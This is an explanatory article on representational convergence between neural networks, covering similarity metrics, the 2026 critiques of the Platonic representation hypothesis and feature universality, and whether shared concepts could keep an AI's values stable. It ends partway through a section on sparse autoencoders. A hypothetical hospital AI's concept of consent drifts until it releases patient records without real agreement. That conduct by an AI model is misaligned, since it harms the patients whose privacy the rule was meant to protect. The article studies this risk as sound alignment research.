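# Representational convergence between AI models, and whether it could keep an AI's values stable

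## What is the claim that shared representations could keep an AI's values stable?

Separately trained neural networks often encode the same inputs in similar ways, even when their designs and training data differ. Researchers call it representational convergence when this similarity grows with the networks' size or ability. Machine learning researchers and neuroscientists study it, and it also interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Some of them hope that if all capable networks learn much the same concepts, those concepts will be dependable enough to base an AI's values on.

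The problem behind this hope is that an AI's concepts can change while the wording of its values stays the same. This is easiest to see in a system that keeps learning after release. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to manage patient records, and its developers have trained it to avoid harm and to share nothing without the patient's consent. It learned what "harm" and "consent" mean from examples, not definitions, and it keeps learning from its daily work. If most of that work is processing forms, its concept of consent may shift over some months from a patient's informed agreement to a ticked box. The system would still follow the rule "share nothing without consent", but it would release records that it would have withheld on the first day.

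Tying the values to something other than a learned concept does not obviously help. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to find out what a person wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a country that the snapshots barely show. The person ranks it equal to a world without the genocide, though they would much prefer the second world if they knew. Their preference is about the genocide, which they can think about only as a concept in their own model of the world. To act on that preference, the AI needs something in its own model that corresponds to that concept. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence the pointers problem. If the AI keeps learning, the correspondence must also survive every later change to its model.

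The anchoring claim is that representational convergence would keep an AI's values stable. If every capable network converges on the same concepts of harm and consent, then further learning should either move a system's concepts closer to those shared ones or leave them unchanged. The values that depend on these concepts would then stay stable as the system learned more.

### Representations, features and read-outs

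A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations, a list that can contain several thousand numbers, and this vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) define a representation as a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*.

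A single number in the vector is often hard for a person to interpret, so researchers tend to look for directions instead. They can collect the vectors for sentences in which someone gets hurt and for sentences in which nobody does, then subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first. This gives a direction, and the distance a new sentence's vector extends along it is a rough score for harm. A property that a network encodes, usually as a direction of this kind, is called a feature. If all the harmful sentences in the sample contain violent verbs, the direction may track violent verbs instead of harm, in which case a sentence about fraud would score as harmless.

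A representation has no effect until a read-out turns it into a judgement or an action. The read-out can be a linear classifier that researchers attach from outside, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input "harmful" if the total is above some threshold. It can also be the network's own later layers, which produce the next word of an answer. In the hospital example, the AI's concept of consent could therefore drift in two ways. The vectors for ticked boxes might move towards the vectors for informed agreement, or all the vectors might stay the same while the later layers began to treat the two alike.

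Learning after the original training can do either. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. In continual learning, training continues as new data arrive, possibly for as long as the system is in use. Both change the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its activations, so the same sentence will generally produce a somewhat different vector afterwards.

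### How researchers score the similarity of two networks

There is no point in comparing two networks' vectors number by number. The vectors may differ in length, and the seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare tables of pairwise similarities, which they call kernels. For a fixed set of inputs, the entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the inner product of their two vectors:

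*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩

The table shows which inputs a network places close together. Two networks given the same inputs produce tables of the same size, even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN), the measure that Huh and colleagues use in their experiments, takes from each table only the *k* nearest neighbours of every item. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the sets of neighbours of item *i* in the two networks, and there are *n* items, then

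mKNN = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

An invented case with six sentences and *k* = 2 shows the arithmetic.

| Sentence | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The nurse lied to the patient. | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| 2. The nurse washed the patient. | 1, 3 | 3, 6 | 0.5 |
| 3. The nurse phoned the patient. | 1, 2 | 2, 6 | 0.5 |
| 4. The broker lied to the client. | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 0.5 |
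| 5. The broker cheated the client. | 4, 6 | 1, 4 | 0.5 |
| 6. The broker phoned the client. | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.33. A low score is right, because network A groups the sentences by workplace and network B groups them by honesty. The score is even lower than the 0.4 expected by chance. Each sentence has only five possible neighbours, and two lists of two drawn at random from five share 0.8 items on average, which is 0.4 of each list. With a thousand items and *k* = 10, the chance score is about 0.01, so it depends heavily on the set-up. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling how the items in one network are matched to those in the other and scoring again. Using these shuffled scores to correct the raw score is called null calibration.

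The example also shows that mKNN reveals little about any one concept. Network A may well have a direction for dishonesty that is too weak to affect which sentences are nearest to each other, but that a classifier could still detect. Two networks can also score highly over thousands of sentences and still differ on consent, if few of the sentences involve it. Rotations matter for stability too, but they don't affect the score. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so comparing the network before and after the rotation would give a perfect score of 1, even though a classifier fitted before the rotation could give wrong answers afterward.

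Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the full tables, so it includes the distant pairs of items that mKNN ignores. It adjusts each table so that its rows and columns average zero, then treats each table as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score is 1 when the adjusted tables match up to a constant factor and 0 when they are uncorrelated.

### The five premises

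High scores on either measure would be far from enough to show that an AI's values are stable. The anchoring claim also depends on all of the following.

1. **Networks converge as they grow.** Separately trained networks must represent the same inputs more and more alike as they become larger or more capable. If the reported growth came from the way of measuring, or stopped at some size, there would be no common point for concepts to settle on.

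2. **The convergence covers value-laden concepts.** These are concepts such as harm, fairness or honesty, whose use carries an evaluation. Networks might come to agree closely about dogs, electrons and French grammar while each drew the line around fairness in its own place.

3. **The shared representation is the one humans mean.** Every network might settle on the same concept and it might be the wrong one, for instance "what people complain about online" where people meant "harm". Agreement among the networks would then make the mistake harder to notice.

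4. **A single model stays near the shared representation while it learns.** Studies of convergence mostly compare networks from separate training runs. A system that learns for months from the forms of one hospital is in a different position, and it could drift away from a point that broad training had brought it to.

5. **The system's motivation is tied to that concept.** A network can represent consent perfectly and use the representation to predict which patients will complain. The concept would then be stable, and the conduct could be anything.

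Any of these five can fail while the other four hold, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the next. Most of the published measurements concern the first. The conclusion applies to values only if the fifth holds, and comparing similarity tables cannot test that because the tables leave out the read-out.

### Who has hoped for this, and who doubts it

The best-known form of the hope in AI alignment is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth began to develop around 2020. It starts with an example from physics. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision until earlier knowledge of those positions is useless. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and only these quantities help predict the box's later behaviour. A tree is supposed to be similar. The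 exact position of each molecule in it has no traceable effect on anything far away, and the concept "tree" summarises the properties that do.

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, split the idea into three claims: the physical world allows such short summaries for most systems; the summaries are the concepts that humans use in everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. He regarded the first two as matters for experiment and the third as partly a matter for proof. He ultimately wanted to build an algorithm that could be placed in an environment and return the concepts natural to it. He and David Lorell have since looked for the proof using natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain how parts of the world depend on one another and that can be recovered from each part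 alone. Researchers who train large networks came to a similar idea by measurement. Huh and colleagues named it the Platonic representation hypothesis: networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Natural abstraction remains a small field, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to the entry *Natural abstractions* in an online review of AI safety research.

The hypothesis helps with alignment only in a strong form, in which there is something close to a single best set of concepts. Different cultures and scientific schools get by with different useful concepts, so without such a set there would be no reason to expect a machine to share its users' concepts.

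Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, applied the idea to values. He argued that a molecule-level simulation of a human would contain that person's values in some sense, but no one could point to where they were. Some trained networks, by contrast, encode "tree" in a single neuron or along one direction, without being designed to. He gave a chance of about 70% that networks trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple encoding of human values. A second round of training, on noisy data about what people want, might then teach the network to use that encoding because doing so is the easiest way to score well. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20% even if the encoding exists, since the data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how people had collected it. He estimated the chance of both steps happening at about 10%.

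So the author closest to the anchoring claim thought even the first success unlikely, and he did not expect it to last by itself. He wrote that alignment reached this way was unlikely to be reliable or to survive a large increase in scale, but that one well-aligned system could help design the next. He has also narrowed his claim about values. He now defends the view that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are one. The research group Dovetail presents a more modest version of the same hope in *Convergence of abstractions*. It suggests that if the environment largely determines which abstractions a system learns, developers may be able to build an AI whose target is the representation of human values in its own world-model, but it adds that this is far from a sufficient plan.

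Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects an AI's concepts to differ from human ones where it matters. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, traced most of their disagreement to this point and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he would not be surprised to find a recognisable thought about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment, and a machine without anything like effort may have no such category. He thinks human values are also "heavily reflective concepts".

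One commenter on the post replied that anything that predicts people well must model what goes on inside them, including their values. That seems right, and it supports the premise that networks come to share value-laden concepts, but not the premise about motivation. Wentworth made much the same distinction when he returned to the exchange a year and a half later, in the comments to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He said an AI might hold the human version of a concept to predict humans, yet use it very differently in its own thinking. Neither man expects present training methods to aim an AI reliably at any goal its builders choose, even where the AI has a suitable concept for it.

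*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) disputes the proposal that all sufficiently capable systems end up with universal representations of reality, which draws on similarities between artificial networks and brains. One could also accept that today's models converge but deny that this makes alignment tractable. The models learn from photographs and texts that people made, and if that is why they resemble one another, the resemblance may last only as long as models are trained on such data.

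## Do neural networks represent the world more alike as they grow?

The first premise of the anchoring claim is that networks converge as they grow. The best-known evidence for it comes from the experiments Huh and colleagues used to introduce the Platonic representation hypothesis. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and texts are like shadows cast by reality.

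Five research groups revisited the question in 2026. None denies that trained networks have a good deal in common, but they disagree about how detailed the similarity is and how much of it grows with network size. The answer also depends on whether two language models are being compared or a language model and a vision model.

### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. They ran the models on photographs from Places-365, a large collection of scenes, and separately measured how many tasks each model could handle in a benchmark of varied vision problems. They grouped the models by benchmark result and computed the average mKNN score within each group. Models that handled many tasks represented the photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. This comparison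 does not isolate a cause. Huh and colleagues name two other possible reasons for the similarity among competent models: researchers tend to aim for human-like performance, and the available hardware suits some designs better than others.

A vision model and a language model cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 Wikipedia images paired with their captions. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, so that corresponding rows of the two similarity tables represented the same image-caption pair. The mKNN score measures how often two images that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. They set *k* to 10, compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

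Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. Better vision models likewise had higher scores with the language models. The language models that scored as most similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on common-sense questions and school mathematics.

The scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that an item's ten nearest neighbours among the images and its ten nearest among the captions had about 1.6 items in common on average, compared with about 0.1 items by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

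Some of the gap must come from the data, because a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher scores. Images also leave things out, and they give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph. Concepts such as consent and fairness are hard to photograph too, so agreement between vision and language models can support the anchoring claim only indirectly.

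### How size alone can raise a similarity score

Larger networks usually have longer vectors and more layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that both can raise a similarity score even when two networks have nothing in common.

They call the effect of longer vectors the width confounder. Suppose the vectors of two networks consist of independent random numbers. The true correlation between any number in one network's vector and any number in the other's is then zero, but the correlation measured over *n* items is typically off by about 1/√*n* in one direction or the other. CKA in effect squares these errors and adds them up, so they cannot cancel. If each vector has *d* numbers, there are *d*² errors, and their squares add up to about *d*²/*n*. CKA then divides by each network's similarity with itself, which leaves a chance similarity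 of order *d*/*n*.

For pure noise, this is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if their vectors had 100 numbers and 0.5 if they had 1,000. Real activations vary along fewer independent directions than noise, so the inflation is smaller, but it still tends to grow with the size of the network. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia experiment, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

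Width does not affect the chance level of mKNN, which is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.0098 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024.

The depth confounder arises because researchers do not know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so they compare every pair and keep the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144. In a simulation with random vectors in every layer, Gröger and colleagues found higher best CKA scores for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

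Their remedy, null calibration, corrects for both effects at once. It works as follows.

1. Compute the real score *s*. If the study reports the best layer pair, *s* is the score of the best pair.
2. Shuffle the items of one network, so that image 1 goes with caption 507, for example, and compute the score again. Use the same shuffle for every layer and again keep the best pair. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
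3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up, here the 191st of 201, as the threshold *τ*.
4. If *s* is no higher than *τ*, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), so that a perfect match still scores 1.

Calibration can reverse an apparent trend toward convergence. In a hypothetical example, two small networks have a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20. Two larger networks have a higher raw CKA of 0.70, but their threshold is 0.65, so their calibrated score is only 0.14.

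### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language models' ranking by ability. After calibration, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another measure that uses all the items at once. For mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They found a similar result with video models, although only the larger ones showed the rising trend in mKNN.

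They conclude that the growth in global similarity largely disappears, but the correlation is still 0.45, so "much weaker" would be more accurate. The result also weakens the original study less than it may seem to, because Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and based their argument on mKNN.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between neighbours matched across networks. They used a form of CKA that gives weight only to items lying close together and compares how close they are. After calibration, it showed no agreement. The networks matched in which items were near each other, but not in how near they were.

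Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods as they become more capable. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one. Networks that agree on every distance between items must also agree on each item's neighbours, but networks that agree only on neighbours can still arrange the items very differently.

### How near is a nearest neighbour?

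Whether this agreement counts as local depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. A vision model and a language model will then both pick it, even if they represent cars differently. A collection of a million images contains many cars, so the vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption that names the same make, and the two choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

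Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the gallery, their term for the collection searched for nearest neighbours. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. With *k* = 10, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. When they counted only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

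The score stayed stable only when *k* grew in proportion to the gallery, at one hundredth of its size. In a gallery of 15 million items, the nearest 150,000 then count as neighbours, and two items in a group that large may share little more than a general category. The original setting of ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about one in a hundred. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was agreement on broad categories. They call this agreement and the global similarity that disappeared "different views of the same coarse overlap".

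The score expected by chance falls in such a large gallery, and 0.008 is still far above it. Gallery size alone doesn't explain the drop, because scores fell much less for networks trained on the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 paired with another vision model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged galleries. Close agreement on fine distinctions is evidently possible, but the vision and language models did not reach it.

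Gallery size also affected the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with DINOv2. With a million items and *k* = 10, stronger models no longer agreed noticeably better than weaker ones. The trend returned when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* to one hundredth of the gallery's size.

They then returned to the original 1,024 pairs to see whether newer language models had continued the rise that Huh and colleagues reported. They tested 55 models, fitted a line relating ability to agreement with DINOv2 in the models from the original study, and checked how well it predicted agreement in the newer ones. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average agreement, which appeared to level off. When they measured ability by text prediction or simple common-sense questions, the line still predicted part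 of the variation. So the levelling-off depends partly on how ability is measured. It also comes from varying only the language models. It appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but stronger vision models of another kind might raise the limit.

To find where agreement stops, Koepke and colleagues compared models on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into classes such as dog breeds. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network, then correlates the rank order of those distances across networks. Pairs of vision models scored between about 0.82 and 0.95. A vision model paired with a language model reached only 51 to 58% of that level, even with captions of several hundred words. Longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions cannot fully explain the gap.

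Vision and language models represented the world alike mainly in a few broad patterns. When the researchers reduced each representation to its three strongest directions of variation, the similarity score between the two kinds of model was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Those directions were similar among models trained on the same kind of data, so they were not noise.

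"Coarse agreement" is a fair description of the overall pattern, but it does not mark an exact boundary. Within a single ImageNet class, where distinctions are finer, agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85% of the level among vision models, a higher share than for the whole set. This may only mean that vision models agree less with each other within a class.

Koepke and colleagues also found a fault in mKNN. When each image has several captions, a caption's nearest neighbour is often another caption for the same image, and the score falls even though the networks have not changed. Real images and texts rarely come in one-to-one pairs, so some of the apparent disagreement between networks in larger collections could come from how the data are matched.

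### The replies

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. Their result could therefore mean that networks agree locally but not globally, or that they agree on relations but not on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations with a global measure that ignores distances.

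Another measure compares two networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all items with the least total length. To build it, one goes through the possible links from shortest to longest and keeps each link that joins two groups not yet connected. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, this share generally rose with model size, as mKNN did. The two measures also ranked the 204 vision–language pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

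You and colleagues then measured agreement on distances as well. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, and the scores fell to between 35 and 39% of their original level. Some fall was inevitable because the measure was stricter. More tellingly, the scores also rose less steeply with model size as the requirement tightened, for both neighbours and spanning trees. This suggests that networks converge on which items belong together, at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

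The spanning tree mostly reflects local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every such tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they measured, these links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The high correlation with mKNN is therefore unsurprising, because both measures mostly count shared near neighbours. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match grew with model size.

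They also found a weakness in null calibration. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, because it depends on how many directions a layer's activations vary in. When researchers shuffle the items and keep the score of the best layer pair, the threshold is close to the highest chance level anywhere in the two networks, even though the best real match may be in different layers. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the real score, calibration will flatten or reverse the trend even when the similarity of particular layers is rising.

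This happened in three of the four language model families they tested. The table gives the correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their results do not establish global convergence, because they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to rule out chance.

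The mKNN trend can depend on how activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activation values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step for the BLOOMZ models and compared middle layers, the correlation between size and mKNN changed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but because a routine preprocessing choice reversed the trend there, evidence for the trend should come from more than one set-up.

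### Does the fall in large galleries count against convergence?

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse of the score in large galleries at least partly to a change of scale. If *k* stays at 10 while the number of items grows, the tenth neighbour gets closer, so the score depends on finer distinctions. As they increased the set from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When they kept *k* at a constant fraction of the set, the score stayed roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues had found.

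The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Both find that vision and language models agree at a coarse scale and much less at a fine one. Shi and colleagues are right that scores from sets of different sizes do not measure the same thing. But the scale changes identically for every pair of networks, and their own figures show that scores fall faster for some pairs than for others. The table below converts their fitted rates of decline into the share of a score that remains when the number of items grows tenfold, with *k* = 10.

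| Pair of networks | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Two language models (Pythia, different random starts) | about 98% |
| Two vision models | about 62% |
| One vision model and one language model | about 27% |
| Chance | 10% |

The figure for language models comes from an easy case, since the Pythia models had the same design and differed only in the random starting point of training. Koepke and colleagues ran a better test, using six language models from different families on the ImageNet captions. Those models ordered the captions within each class in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so language models given the same text agree even on fine distinctions.

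Shi and colleagues found that the vision and language models they tested disagree about which items are further apart, not only about how far apart they are. They looked for a rule that would convert one model's distances into the other's while keeping their order. If the models differed only in how they stretched the distances, such a rule would remove the disagreement. After a simple adjustment of scale and offset, allowing any such rule removed a median of about 0.1% of the disagreement or less.

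### What might the shared part consist of?

A proposal by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, would explain why neighbours match better than distances. They suggest that networks share a list of which attributes each item has. For a photograph of a wet dog on a beach, the list might include "dog", "wet" and "sand". They write a network's representation of an item *X* as

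*f*(*X*) = *A*(*Z*(*X*) ⊙ *M*) + *η*

*Z*(*X*) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes apply to *X*, and it is the same for every network. *M* gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ means the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. *A* turns each attribute into a direction in the network's activation space, and *η* is error. *M*, *A* and *η* can all differ between networks. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the error is small, two items lie close together when they share many attributes. An item will then have mostly the same neighbours in different networks, but its distances from them will vary with each network's attribute strengths.

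Bangachev and colleagues tested this on 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and combined image–text models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break another network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Two networks usually agreed better on these features than on the original activations, especially when one worked with images and the other with text. The researchers discarded features that were active on more than a tenth of the items, which may account for some of the gain. Just subtracting each network's average vector also raised agreement in every pair, so some of the apparent difference between networks is an offset that is the same for every item.

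Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to concepts expressed in words. They gave common English words to language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, and compared which words each model placed close together within groups of 500. Agreement between models declined steadily as words became rarer. The decline followed the inverse square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error of an estimate normally depends on the number of observations. It persisted when the researchers used only words of one grammatical type, or only words that every model processes as a single unit.

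If the pattern extends from words to concepts, networks will differ most in how they represent concepts that are rare in their training data. An average over common words would then overstate how similarly they represent a specialised idea, such as what counts as consent from a patient with dementia. But the models in these experiments had at most four billion parameters, and Bangachev and colleagues note that leading systems now have more than a trillion. Such systems are trained on far more text, which should reduce the error on rare words if this explanation is correct.

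### What a careful reader can assert

The evidence indicates that agreement between vision models and language models on broad categories is well above chance. Among models available up to 2024, this broad agreement rose with ability. Whether it is still rising depends on how ability is measured, and the one study that compared models on a million items found no such rise at a finer scale. Nobody has yet shown that vision and language models are converging on a single representation, in which the distances between items match as well as which items are neighbours, but the 2026 corrections do not rule this out.

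Two language models already agree closely, even on fine distinctions. These figures measure the current level of agreement, so they do not show how much of it came with size. That matters less for the anchoring claim than for the Platonic representation hypothesis. An AI that applies a rule about consent will probably have learned the concept mainly from text, and the anchoring claim depends more on such systems sharing the concept than on agreement rising smoothly with size.

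Similarities between language models may still come from the human writing they were trained on rather than from the world it describes. Agreement with networks trained only on images would help distinguish these explanations, but the evidence is coarsest for that comparison.

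## Do different networks learn the same individual features?

Two language models can arrange their vectors for sentences in the same way even if no neuron (a single number in the activation vector) in one behaves like any neuron in the other. Scores such as mKNN and CKA cannot detect this mismatch because rotations do not affect them. In the invented example below, network B's vectors are network A's rotated by 45 degrees.

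| Sentence | Network A: neurons 1 and 2 | Network B: neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The man hit his neighbour. | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| The man lied to his neighbour. | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| The man tricked his neighbour into drinking poison. | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Network A has one neuron for harm and one for deception. In network B, neuron 2 responds equally to both, and neuron 1 outputs zero when both are present. Network B can still distinguish harm from deception, because the direction halfway between its two neurons has exactly the same values as A's harm neuron.

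The anchoring claim requires that a developer can identify something in the network as the concept of harm. This could be a neuron, a feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or a direction that changes the model's output when added to the activations. How closely different networks match depends heavily on which of these three is compared.

### Single neurons

The search for matching neurons began with vision models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes running several models on the same images and keeping a pair of units only if each is among the other's nearest matches. Some of the units found in every model responded to edges, and others to faces.

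Few neurons match between language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. It correlated the activity of every neuron with that of every neuron in the other models over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts consistently active on the same inputs. Most of these were easy to interpret. Some made the next-word prediction more or less certain, and others ruled a particular set of words in or out. These roles in predicting text are very different from representing a concept such as consent.

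*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, and most that were universal after 100,000 training steps were still universal after 300,000. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions considerably, while doing the same to all the other neurons changed little. This is surprising if the large majority of neurons are not universal, as Gurnee and colleagues found, so the result needs repeating. The persistence is mildly encouraging for the anchoring claim, but the models were still in their original training, where features can persist much more easily than when a model later learns from a single hospital's forms.

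Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the count to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They compared models from different families and kept pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match over about 10 million tokens. The number of matches grew roughly as

matches = *c* · *N*^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

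where *N* is the number of neurons and *c* is a constant. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only three to five times as many matches, and their share of all neurons falls by between a half and two-thirds. Vision models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend, so the matching method alone does not explain the growth.

The matched neurons also became more selective with size, and more of them specialised in fields such as code and mathematics. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to limited space. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so it can devote a neuron only to the features that most improve its predictions. It spreads the others over many neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. If this is right, consent would have its own matching neuron only if the concept improved text prediction enough.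 Otherwise, every network could represent consent without having a matching neuron for it.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers use SAEs to recover features that a network has spread over many neurons. An SAE takes an activation vector *h* and computes

*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

The list *z* gives the strength of each feature, and the function σ keeps most of them at zero. The vector *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of *h*, and training makes the two as similar as possible. Each column of the decoder matrix *W*_d is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding row of the encoder matrix *W*ₑ determines when that feature becomes active.

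An SAE's features come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs means first deciding which features correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for SAEs from different language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

1. They ran the same text through both models and measured how strongly each feature in one SAE correlated with each feature in the other.
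2. They paired every feature with the one it correlated with most.
3. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner.
4. They compared how the directions of the remaining features were arranged in the two SAEs.

Only 10 to 30% of the pairs typically remained for the last step. Lan and colleagues compared the arrangements with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate best and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), applied here to features instead of inputs, checks whether the same pairs of features are far apart in both SAEs.

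For the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA gave only 0.195, although random pairs scored close to zero. SVCCA can stretch and rotate one arrangement of features to fit the other, while RSA compares the distances between features in each arrangement. The gap between the two scores fits the earlier finding that networks agree less on distances than on which items belong together.

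Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to the same subject. In two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotion words such as "rage" had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. In two Gemma models, the scores were 0.60 and 0.12. These results suggest that networks share some structure for words close to human concerns, but a feature that responds to "rage" need not contain any judgement about rage.

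These scores come from favourable cases, because the filtering kept pairs that already shared keywords, and the models in each pair used the same tokenizer and often came from related families. Features that responded similarly also did not always have similar geometry. Some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

### The same network can yield different features

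An SAE's own training affects which features it finds, so differences between two SAEs need not come from the language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated this effect by training SAEs on the same activations from the same model, in the same order, and varying only the SAEs' random starting weights.

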